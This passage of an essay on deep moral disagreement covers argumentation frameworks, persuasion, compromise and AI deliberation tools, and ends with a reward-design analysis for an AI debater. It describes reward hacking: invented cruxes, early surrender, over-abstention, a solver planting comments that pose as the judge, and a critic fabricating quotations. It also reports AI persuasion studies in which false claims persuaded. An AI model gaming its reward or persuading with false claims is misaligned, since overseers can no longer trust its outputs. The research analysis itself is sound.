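- **Poverty** (life): nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he couldn't pay. He therefore doesn't have to pay even if he can. This attacks compensation.

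Without the argument from poverty, nothing attacks compensation, so every audience accepts it. Compensation defeats ownership because both arguments are about property, which leaves nothing to attack necessity. People should therefore agree that Hal may take the insulin but has to compensate Carla, whether they put life or property first. This seems to be Coleman's view.

Christie doesn't want to insist on compensation, so he adds the argument from poverty, which attacks the compensation argument. For people who put life first, this attack succeeds. The ownership argument then survives, but its attack on the necessity argument fails because they rank life above property. For people who put property first, the attack on compensation fails, and compensation defeats ownership as before.

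| Argument | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Accepted | Accepted |
| Ownership | Accepted | Defeated |
| Compensation | Defeated | Accepted |
| Poverty | Accepted | Accepted |

Both audiences still accept that Hal was justified in taking the insulin, though for different reasons. They disagree about whether he has to pay. A debater could therefore say, "You both think Hal was justified. You disagree about compensation because one of you ranks life above property and the other does the reverse," instead of saying that the two people "have different views about life and property". Anyone who accepts the list of arguments can check this explanation by going through the steps or by asking the two people. If the one who puts life first still thinks Hal should pay, the debater has either misjudged her ranking or left out an argument.

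The framework can also show which facts still matter. Suppose someone objects that Hal endangered Carla's life by taking her insulin. This is an argument about life, so it can defeat the necessity argument under either ranking unless someone can answer it. Possible answers are that Carla isn't in danger if Hal properly compensates her, or that she had plenty of insulin. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that everyone has to rank above all others, since people who let their values override the facts are engaging in wishful thinking.

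For people who put property first, compensation answers the objection, so Hal was justified however much insulin Carla had. People who put life first have already rejected compensation because of the argument from poverty. They should think Hal was justified if Carla had plenty of insulin and unjustified if she didn't. Her supply is therefore a crux only for people who put life first, and a report that mentioned only the two groups' values would leave that out.

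Bench-Capon's method also shows what kind of argument could still work. Someone who wants Hal to pay might reply to Christie that we prosecute starving people who steal food. That argument is about property, so people who put life first will let the argument from poverty override it. Changing their minds would take another argument about life. Similarly, one of the two friends could argue that a promise to keep a secret doesn't cover secrets that put someone in serious danger. If the other accepted this, the argument for keeping quiet would fail even for someone who put promises first. Before giving a bedrock report, a debater should try arguments that rely on the value the listener ranks highest.

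The framework has its own limits. It assumes that the parties agree about which arguments exist and which attack which. If Caprioglio Panizza is right that people in a deep moral disagreement can't accept each other's considerations as reasons, they may not agree on which arguments exist. A ranking also ignores how much of each value is at stake, so it can't represent A and B's dispute, where each would put autonomy first when the gain in welfare is small and welfare first when it is large. And the number of possible rankings grows quickly, from 2 for two values to 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, and his method needs fewer steps if the parties' own rankings are known. But a debater that brings in five or six values when two would do makes its report much harder to check.

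### What the report means to a realist, a relativist and an expressivist

Both friends could accept the bedrock report and still disagree about what follows from it, because philosophers disagree about what a moral disagreement is. This needn't affect how anyone checks the report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers on all sides largely agree about which disputes are moral and how people typically behave in them.

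A moral realist thinks there is a fact about whether preventing this harm outweighs keeping this promise. If so, one of the friends has a false belief. The report places the error in how one of them weighs promises against harm, but it doesn't identify which one. If Feldman is right that an equal's disagreement counts against one's own view, the report might still make both friends less sure of their answers, because neither can now suppose that the other has missed a non-moral fact. To that extent it has some value to a realist on the moral question, even though it favours neither answer.

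Realists also have a reason to doubt reports that a dispute comes down to basic values, since lasting disagreement between well-informed people is hard for their view to explain. They may therefore prefer to think that nobody has found the decisive argument yet. Some realists instead allow that a few moral questions have no correct answer, for example because the values involved can't be compared. Critics reply that competent people would notice this and stop being confident, but that people in the fiercest moral disputes usually are confident.

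A relativist thinks that whether a moral claim is true depends on someone's standards. In the simplest version of this view, someone who says eating meat is wrong is only reporting that she disapproves of it, and someone who says it is fine is reporting that he doesn't, so both can be telling the truth. On views like this, learning that the friends differ on basic values matters a great deal to the moral question. If they shared standards, one of them would have misapplied them, and argument might reveal the mistake. But when their standards differ, both may be right by their own, so there may be no mistake to find.

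The usual objection is that this turns obvious disagreements into misunderstandings. Some relativists reply that the friends still disagree because their attitudes clash. Others say that the friends are arguing about a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. An onlooker could then say that at most one of them is right, but only by the onlooker's own standards.

Expressivists such as Stevenson think that moral judgments express attitudes. Stevenson distinguished disagreement *in* attitude from disagreement *about* attitudes, which is an ordinary disagreement in belief. A bedrock report is a claim about the friends' attitudes, so they can both believe it and remain as opposed as before. This explains how the report can be informative without settling their dispute.

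Stevenson thought that people may leave a difference in attitude alone if it won't lead to a clash, or if they think the other person is too set in their ways to change. The friends can't leave their dispute alone if both care what the woman does. She will either break her promise or keep it, so one of them will be disappointed. Each therefore has a reason to keep trying to persuade the other, even after both have accepted the report.

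## What can the parties do when no evidence would move them?

The two friends may agree that they differ on basic values, but the woman they are advising still has to keep her promise or break it. They could both suspend judgment, but that wouldn't help her decide. They could also try to change each other's minds by means other than reasoning, look for a compromise, agree on who should decide, or try to understand each other without expecting to agree.

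### Persuasion without reasons

Fogelin quotes a passage from *On Certainty* in which Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. Wittgenstein would give them reasons, but he thinks that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". His only example is missionaries converting natives. Aikin and Talisse, in *Deep Disagreements*, ask what persuasion means here and how the missionary example explains it. The question is fair because some missionaries ran schools and others had the backing of soldiers, so the example doesn't settle whether persuasion includes force.

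The best defence of persuasion is that some of it is honest. One friend could take the other to meet the person in danger. This adds no new premise, but the other friend may take the harm more seriously after seeing whom it would fall on. Frightening her is harder to defend, because fear would work just as well for the opposite conclusion, for example if someone asked her to imagine what people will say if she breaks her word. The better persuader would then win even if their answer was wrong.

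Fogelin asks what would be wrong with using persuasion from the start, and he partly answers the question himself. Unlike people who only want to persuade, those who offer arguments claim to rely on ground that both sides accept, and others can hold them to that claim. Adams adds that the moral authority of an agreement depends partly on how people reached it.

AI has made persuasion much cheaper, and there is now good evidence of how well it works. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader, not knowing whether it was a human or an AI, and then rated the position again. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world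 champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand.

| Human persuaders | Shift towards the position (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

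The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

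*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The AI's conversations seem to fall in between, because the AI offered what looked like reasons, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

An AI seems to persuade less well when it gives no reasons. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to argue against conspiracy theories without evidence or reasoning, 5.7% of the people who began above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions persuaded no better than those who relied on facts. Fogelin's remedy, persuasion without reasons, may therefore be weakest in the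 disputes he recommends it for, where there are no more facts to offer. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested a dispute about basic values.

The effects also fade. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

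Hiding the attempt to persuade doesn't seem to help. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

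A policy that people must live with for decades needs support that outlasts the effect of persuasion. Persuasion is better suited to a single decision, such as whether the woman reveals the secret. But it can also do the most damage in such decisions, because she can't take the secret back once the effect wears off.

### Compromise

Compromise has a good defence when people give different weights to the same values. In the dispute over bicycle helmets, A thinks the loss of choice is as bad as 5 serious injuries a year, and B thinks it is as bad as 15. Suppose the law would prevent 10 such injuries a year, 8 of them on a few busy roads that account for half of all cycling. A law for those roads alone would take away about half as much choice, which A would count as about 2.5 injuries and B as about 7.5, so both could prefer it to having no law.

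| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 |
| Law for all roads | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Law for busy roads only | 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 | 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 |

Both A and B prefer the limited law to the full law and to no law, even though neither has changed their mind about autonomy. They could only find this option by working out what each objects to and how strongly. The limited law wouldn't satisfy C, who thinks any such law is wrong, even one that covers fewer roads.

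Adams objects that a compromise can suit the people negotiating but fail the person the decision is about. He imagines a doctor who wants to give a patient both a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe) and a feeding tube, while the family wants neither. An ethics consultant gets them to agree to the tracheostomy without the feeding tube, so that each side gets part of what it wanted. But the consultant was there to help find what was best for the patient, and nobody had argued that a tracheostomy alone was best.

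The objection is strong, but it doesn't give the doctor and the family an alternative if they disagree about what is best for the patient. They can at least ask whether anyone would defend the compromise for the patient's sake. If each would rather accept the other's plan than have only one of the two procedures performed, they should reject the compromise.

The woman could do something similar with her promise. She might warn the person in danger without explaining how she knows, or ask whoever confided in her to release her from it. Asking for a release has little downside if there is time. The warning is riskier because it could be too vague to protect anyone and still give away the secret.

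### Agreeing on a procedure

People who disagree about what to do may still agree about who should decide. Both friends probably accept that the decision belongs to the woman, since she made the promise. A friend who thinks she chose wrongly can still accept that the choice was hers. The person in danger might not accept this so readily.

Societies need procedures for disputes that don't belong to one person. Michael Lynch, who traces deep disagreements to clashing epistemic principles, proposed a thought experiment called the method game for choosing which ways of forming beliefs a society should support, for example by teaching them in schools. Whitcomb, in a review of Lynch's book *In Praise of Reason*, describes the rules:

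1. You will soon move to a parallel world that looks like ours, with people whose psychology is like ours.
2. You keep your values and your knowledge of this world, but you don't know which ways of forming beliefs are reliable in the other one.
3. You choose which of them society will support there, with your own interests in mind.

Lynch thinks players would choose methods that people use naturally, can check for themselves, can repeat, can judge together and can apply to many problems. Observation and logical inference fit this description, but consulting the Bible doesn't. If ordinary people couldn't check a method, the powerful could use it to impose their will on everyone else. The game gives Henry, the neighbour who reads the Bible literally, a practical reason to support teaching geology in schools without first proving that geology is more reliable than the Bible. Lynch calls this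 kind of approach epistemic contractarianism (*After the Spade Turns*, 2016).

Whitcomb doubts that everyone would choose as Lynch expects. Players keep their values, so a very religious player might want society to consult the Bible out of respect for God, even if she knew little about its reliability. He also points out that some silly methods have most of the features Lynch lists. For instance, the rule "believe nothing" can be applied to every problem, and anyone can check whether you are following it.

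In *An agonistic response to deep disagreement*, Lagewaard (2021) objects that we can learn little about the actual world from the game. She also worries that limiting which reasons count in public will exclude the reasons that marginalised people give.

Even if the game works, its players choose ways of finding things out, and the two friends already agree about those. The game could help Henry and Richard decide what schools should teach about the age of the Earth, but it can't help anyone decide how much a promise matters.

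Lynch based his game on the work of John Rawls, an American political philosopher who did address differences in values. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own wealth, talents, religion or aims in life. They therefore know much less than Lynch's players do.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that free societies will always contain reasonable people with incompatible moral and religious outlooks. This reasonable pluralism, as he called it, arises partly because moral evidence is complicated and partly because people's different lives lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. He hoped that such people could still reach an overlapping consensus, accepting the same basic political principles for different reasons. For example, a Christian might support religious freedom because she thinks forced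 faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks the state has no authority over belief. Rawls contrasted such a consensus with a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win.

An overlapping consensus can let people accept a decision they think is wrong. Rawls later wrote that Catholics who lose a vote on abortion can recognise the law as legitimate, keep arguing against it, and refuse to have abortions themselves. Michael Sandel replied that it is reasonable to set aside the moral status of the fetus for political purposes only if the Catholic view of it is false. He compared Rawls's position with that of Stephen Douglas, who wanted each American territory to decide for itself whether to permit slavery. Being free to abstain from a practice doesn't reassure someone who thinks it violates another person's rights.

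### When people dispute the procedure

People can disagree about who should decide as deeply as they disagree about the original question. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses this problem for the rules that AI systems should follow. If we knew which rules were right, that alone would justify using them. But reasonable people disagree about the rules, and even about whether there are right answers, which leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Some people want to fill it by giving everyone affected a say, while others would defer to experts in ethics. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither approach is enough on its own and suggest combining them.

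One argument for voting comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, supporters of expert rule can use the same theorem to justify a vote among experts. The theorem also assumes the question has a right answer, which some people who doubt there are moral facts would deny.

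Adding another procedure to choose between procedures only postpones the problem, since people can reject that one too. The losers of a vote often accept the result because they care more about keeping the system than about winning this time. They are less likely to accept it when the stakes are high or when they lose every vote. If the losers reject the result, the parties may still reach a truce or let different places have different rules. Lagewaard would give up the aim of consensus and treat continuing conflict as valuable in itself. This seems right for a long public controversy, in which the losers can campaign to change the law, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to treat a patient today.

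### Clarifying values

People can also talk about a dispute without trying to end it. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements*, built an AI prototype called CONSIDER for this purpose. They designed it for disputes such as abortion and immigration, which persist even in good conditions, threaten people's sense of identity and are hard to discuss in public. It works in five stages:

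1. The user chooses a topic and narrows it to a specific question, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. An AI asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user can correct.
3. A separate AI writes a profile of someone with opposing values, including the commitments that this person would refuse to give up.
4. Another AI argues from that profile. It also tries to work out which parts of the dispute are about facts and which are about values.
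5. Other AIs analyse the conversation and show the user where the two sides agreed, where they didn't, and which moral concerns came up.

The separate profile is there to stop the AI from drifting towards the user's view, or from simply reversing whatever the user says.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues spend much of their paper on what they call the goal problem, the question of what a tool like this should try to achieve. Some researchers measure success by whether people move towards the middle of an opinion scale. But someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the AI. Other tools help people reason consistently from their own values, which doesn't help much when two people hold consistent but opposing values.

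They therefore chose value clarification as the goal, meaning that users should come to understand their own commitments and where these conflict with someone else's. They take the idea from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill thought that people should engage with opposing views because those views might be true or partly true, or might help people understand why they believe what they do. People can gain all these benefits without agreeing.

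This is a sensible goal for a dispute without a crux, but it's unclear whether the tool achieves it. Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but nobody has published a study of its effects on users. The tool might make people more certain of their views, encourage them to treat the conversation as a contest, or present only a narrow range of opposing views. It also can't search for evidence, even when it classifies part of a dispute as factual. Its final stage rates how humble users were about their own knowledge, which could favour less certain users, much like the opinion scales that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise.

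Value clarification also doesn't settle the decision. The friends could come to understand each other's views very well and still give the woman opposite advice. She might get more out of the exercise than they do, since she has to decide which value matters more to her.

### Drafting a shared statement

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed instead to write a statement that a group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the draft with the best predicted rankings overall, then uses the members' criticisms of it to write a new version.

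Researchers have tested it far more than CONSIDER. In the trials, group members tended to prefer the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and outside judges rated them as clearer, more informative and fairer. Groups were often less divided afterwards. An online citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether such systems could help large numbers of people deliberate well and on equal terms.

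The results are encouraging for groups that have some common ground. But people can endorse a statement that doesn't resolve their dispute. Both friends could endorse "Promises matter a great deal, but preventing serious harm can sometimes justify breaking one," and still disagree about this promise. A system designed to find statements people will endorse may tend to produce sentences like that. One could check for this by asking members who endorse a statement what it implies about a particular case.

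### What each option needs to know

Another reason to be wary of persuasion is that a persuader needs to know only what will move the listener, not whether the dispute has a crux. If the friends had missed a crux, they would stop looking for it once one of them had persuaded the other.

Compromise requires much more information. The parties need to know roughly how much of one value each would give up for another, whether anyone refuses to trade at all, and whom the decision affects. A and B wouldn't have arrived at the limited helmet law if they had known only that they "disagree about autonomy".

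A decision procedure can work even if nobody understands why the parties disagree. The parties do need to know whose decision it is and whether the losers would accept the result, and they should ask before anyone knows who has won. It also helps to know whether they can reverse the decision, because a vote taken before anyone has found the crux does less harm if people can vote again.

Value clarification depends most on separating facts from values correctly. If CONSIDER mislabeled two parents' disagreement about whether uniforms reduce bullying as a difference in values, the parents might come to respect each other's values and never check the bullying figures.

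## What should a crux reward pay when there is no crux?

An AI debater could mistake a factual dispute for a difference in values, as CONSIDER might with the two parents. It could also make the opposite mistake and tell the two friends that their dispute depends on some fact. They might then spend weeks studying something that wouldn't change either friend's advice. The reward used in training will strongly affect which mistake a debater makes. Nobody appears to have trained a debater on moral disputes with a crux reward, so the case for any particular reward rests on argument and on experiments with related rewards.

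### How a simple crux reward goes wrong

A debater that gets a reward of 1 for naming a crux and nothing otherwise has a reason to invent one for the friends, such as whether broken promises erode trust. If the scorer asks the friends whether trust matters here, both will probably say yes, and the debater gets the reward. To catch this, the scorer would have to ask each friend what they would advise if trust survived and if it didn't.

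Even without this incentive, models propose cruxes that sound plausible but aren't real. Reber and colleagues asked a model what a set of forecasts about a Frontier Airlines bankruptcy would differ on, and it suggested whether the airline would have enough cash and credit to avoid filing. That question is clearly important, but if its answer is the same in every forecast, it can't explain why the forecasts differ.

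A scorer might also judge the question by its wording, since a good crux is usually clear, factual and disputed. The debater could then ask the friends how often people who reveal a secret get found out. They may well disagree, and a psychologist could study it, but the answer wouldn't change either friend's advice. CruxBench avoids this problem by scoring price changes, but moral verdicts don't have prices.

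Another option is to reward the debater if the parties end up closer together, but parties can agree without learning anything. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had language models debate the 1,000 dilemmas that had most divided a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two or three models assigned blame, explained their verdicts, and had up to four rounds to agree. They answered simultaneously in one format and took turns in the other.

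When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of the dilemmas, compared with 28.2% for Claude. GPT-4.1 was far more compliant when they took turns. The two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. When all three models took turns, they eventually agreed on virtually every dilemma. If debaters were rewarded for agreement, one could therefore gain more by arranging the speaking order than by understanding the dispute.

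The transcripts might not show this. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also recorded which values the models cited. When two models answered simultaneously, the overlap in the values they cited rose by 30–60% if they first disagreed and later agreed, compared with 6–17% if they never agreed. One model may have persuaded the other, or one may have copied the other's reasons along with its verdict. A scorer who saw both models citing the same values couldn't tell which had happened.

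The obvious fix, rewarding bedrock reports as well, will make a debater stop looking for a crux early if the reward for such a report is nearly as large as the reward for finding one. Telling people that they have different values takes no work, so the debater will say it about every dispute, including those over school uniforms.

### How much should a bedrock report earn?

A simple model shows the trade-off. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

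- A real crux passes the scorer's check and pays 1.
- An invented crux passes with chance *f* = 0.3, and also pays 1 if it passes.
- A bedrock report pays *r*.
- The dispute has a crux with probability *p* = 0.4.
- A search costs *c* = 0.1 and finds the crux if there is one.

A debater that has searched for a crux and found none can earn *r* by saying so, or *f* on average by inventing one. It has a reason to be honest only if *r* is greater than *f*.

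The debater could also skip the search and collect *r* immediately. If it searches and then reports honestly, it earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *c* on average. Searching is therefore worthwhile if:

p + (1 − p)r − c > r

This simplifies to *r* < 1 − *c*/*p*, or *r* < 0.75 here, so *r* has to lie between 0.3 and 0.75. The table shows what each strategy earns on average.

| Strategy | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
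|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then report honestly | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.78 |
| Search, then invent a crux if there is none | **0.48** | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Report a value difference without searching | 0 | 0.50 | **0.80** |
| Invent a crux without searching | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If bedrock reports earn no reward, the debater's best strategy is to search for a crux and invent one whenever the search fails. In 100 disputes, it would find 40 real cruxes and invent 60. Of the invented ones, 18 would pass, so nearly a third of the cruxes that passed would be fake.

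It seems best to set *r* only a little above *f*. Some disputes are more likely than others to have a crux, and a debater that can tell them apart will search only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.7, it would give up immediately on any dispute with less than a one-in-three chance of having a crux. With *r* at 0.4, it would give up immediately only if the chance were below one in six.

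For some disputes, no fixed reward for reporting "no crux" works. If the chance of a crux is below about 14%, any reward high enough to prevent invented cruxes is also high enough to make searching pointless. Moral dilemmas could easily fall in this range. The range of workable rewards also shrinks if searches miss real cruxes. If a search finds only half of them, the upper limit falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

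A challenger can raise the upper limit. Suppose a second debater looks for a crux whenever the first one gives a bedrock report. If the first debater missed a crux, the challenger exposes it with chance *d*, which cancels the payment. Giving up without searching then earns only *r*(1 − *pd*) on average, and the upper limit becomes:

(1 − c/p) / (1 − d)

If *d* is 0.5, the limit is 1.5. A bedrock report could then earn the same reward as a crux without giving the debater a reason to give up early.

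The model treats *f* as fixed, which is probably its least realistic assumption. A debater in training gets thousands of chances to learn which invented cruxes pass. If *f* rose from 0.3 to 0.8, no payment would work without a challenger, and a payment of 0.4 would no longer be enough to make honesty worthwhile. So the scorer has to keep testing the check during training, for example with disputes written to have no crux, like the friends'.

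### Rewards for admitting ignorance

Researchers have faced a similar problem with factual questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Always guessing therefore gives a model the highest expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests reviewed in the paper used this kind of right-or-wrong grading.

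They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. It would then get 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and at 0.9 it is 9.

A crux reward could use the same idea. Suppose a bedrock report scores zero and a crux that fails the check loses *k* points. Inventing a crux then loses points on average if *k* is greater than *f*/(1 − *f*), which is about 0.43 when *f* is 0.3. With *k* above that threshold, the debater has no reason to invent a crux. It also has no reason to surrender early, because surrendering scores zero.

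This is neater than looking for the right *r*, but the penalty has to be modest. If the check wrongly rejected one real crux in five and the penalty were 9, a debater would lose 1 point on average by naming a real crux. A debater that reports bedrock is also claiming more than one that answers "I don't know", because it is making a claim about two people that can be false. If it earned zero either way, it would have no reason to work out which values divide them.

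Other researchers have used such scores in training, with mixed results. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The model kept abstaining under this reward, but almost stopped when rewarded only for being right or wrong. *TIAR* (2026) objects that the three-way reward sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% however hard the questions are. It instead bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model's own attempts succeed, from 1 if they all fail to −1 if they all succeed.

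By analogy, a bedrock report could earn a higher reward after many failed searches for a crux. But a debater that did the searching itself could raise its reward by searching badly, so someone else would have to do it.

The more serious problem is that models may learn to abstain far too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that three-way rewards can make models abstain too often early in training and never recover. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats a fixed reward for stopping partway through reasoning as a way to control how often a model gives up. But the reward gave little control when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried five different values for abstaining in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. When abstentions and mistakes both earned −1, the model answered nearly every question. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 made it answer far fewer, and raising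 it further had little consistent effect.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. A model learns about answering only from the answers it gives, so once it almost always abstains, it has very little to learn from. Training usually includes a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but they prove that this pull can fade at the same rate as the learning signal from its answers.

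They tested this on a small model, using a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, measured on 500 questions it could answer well, fell from about 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right about 95% of the time. A larger model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps, though they ran that experiment only once.

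A debater that practised mostly on moral dilemmas, with a penalty for failed cruxes, could meet the same conditions. Naming a crux would usually lose points, so the debater might stop naming them even in disputes like the one about uniforms. The range of 0.3 to 0.75 in the model above therefore describes which strategy would score highest, but the debater might not learn that strategy in training.

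To remedy this, Che and colleagues remove the option of abstaining during training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and the reward depends on both. After training, its developers decide how confident it must be for an answer to be shown. Zhang and colleagues similarly train a model only to answer well, then use a separate measure of confidence to withhold doubtful answers. Its error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of a model trained with TruthRL's reward when both answered the same share of questions.

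A debater could work the same way. It would always name its best candidate for a crux and estimate the chance that settling it would change each party's view. If even the best candidate had only a 5% chance of changing anyone's view, the debater's operators could treat that as grounds for a bedrock report.

### Four ways to pay

The table compares four designs. The entries follow from the arguments in this section, since nobody has tested the designs against each other.

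| Payment for a bedrock report | Invented cruxes | Side issues | Agreement without insight | Early surrender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tempting without a penalty | Tempting without a penalty | Pays if the scorer counts agreement | Not tempting |
| A fixed sum | Not worthwhile if *r* > *f* | Not worthwhile if they rarely pass | Still pays if the scorer counts agreement | Tempting if *r* is too high |
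| A sum if the report survives a challenge | The challenger may invent them too | The challenger may raise them too | Depends on who judges the challenge | Less tempting if the challenger is good |
| A score for predicting verdicts on altered cases | Loses points | Loses points | Earns nothing in itself | Loses points if the cases include the missed crux |

A fixed reward is easy to run, but a debater gets the same reward for saying "you have different values" as for explaining how much each person would give up. The debater has no reason to give the fuller account, and a vague report is harder to refute.

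#### Paying for a report that survives a challenge

There is good evidence that an opponent can help people judge claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters on opposite sides or a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly chosen side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debaters and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. The debaters' advantage was clear among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it could have been due to chance.

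The adviser did the most damage when it argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. Only about half of those judgments were still right afterwards. A lone debater that wrongly told two parents they had no crux might be just as convincing.

To decide whether a challenge has succeeded, it would be better to ask the two friends separately whether the proposed crux would change their advice than to have a language model judge it. Carro and colleagues ran debates between language models on 145 moral and other subjective questions, with another model as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge clearly favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings. It also chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was arguing. If a judge like this ruled on challenges, a challenger could win by having the last word, or because the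 judge already leaned towards treating promises as less important than harm.

The challenger also needs the right incentives. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, but fell without one as the solver learned tricks such as writing comments that posed as the judge's.

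The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned a low reward, and it had started to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. They also had to limit its word count, because otherwise it won almost every time by writing at length. Letting debates end in a draw, which is roughly what a bedrock report does, didn't help in early experiments.

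A challenger that was rewarded only for overturning bedrock reports would probably behave like this critic. Suppose it invents a crux when it can't find a real one, and its inventions also pass 30% of the time. A true bedrock report would then earn only 0.7*r* on average, so *r* would have to be above 0.43, rather than 0.3, to keep the first debater honest. The upper limit wouldn't change. The challenger should therefore face the same check as the first debater and lose something when its crux fails.

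None of these experiments rewarded debaters for showing that a dispute had no crux, and none measured whether a question the debaters raised would have changed a party's mind. The debates on moral questions involved no training and no human judges. The experiments that improved accuracy used questions with known answers, and the Google DeepMind researchers warn that value judgments may behave differently. So nobody knows what *f* or *d* would be in a moral dispute.

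#### Paying for predictions

A debater could instead predict how each party would judge altered versions of the case. Some versions would change a fact, for example by stipulating that the friends' trust will survive. Others would change the stakes, for example by making the harm milder or the promise more solemn. The parties would give their verdicts separately, without seeing the predictions.

If the debater assigns probability *q* to a verdict, its score could be 1 − (*y* − *q*)², where *y* is 1 if the party gives that verdict and 0 if not. This rule rewards honest probabilities, and Che and colleagues use it to train their model's confidence reports.

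Suppose the debater claims that the friends' dispute depends on trust. It should then predict that the friend who favours keeping the secret would change sides if trust were sure to survive. If it gives this a 90% chance and the friend doesn't change sides, it scores 0.19. A debater that reported a value difference and gave the change a 10% chance would score 0.99. If two parents do have a crux, the debater that finds it will also score well, by predicting that they would change their minds. Nobody has to choose *r*, because an accurate account scores the same whether or not it includes a crux.

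Precise reports also score higher than vague ones. In the dispute over bicycle helmets, someone who knew that A's threshold was 5 injuries a year and B's was 15 could predict both people's verdicts on laws preventing 3, 8 and 20 injuries. With 90% confidence in each prediction, they would score 0.99. If they were told only "you disagree about autonomy" and this left them at 50% on every verdict, they would score 0.75.

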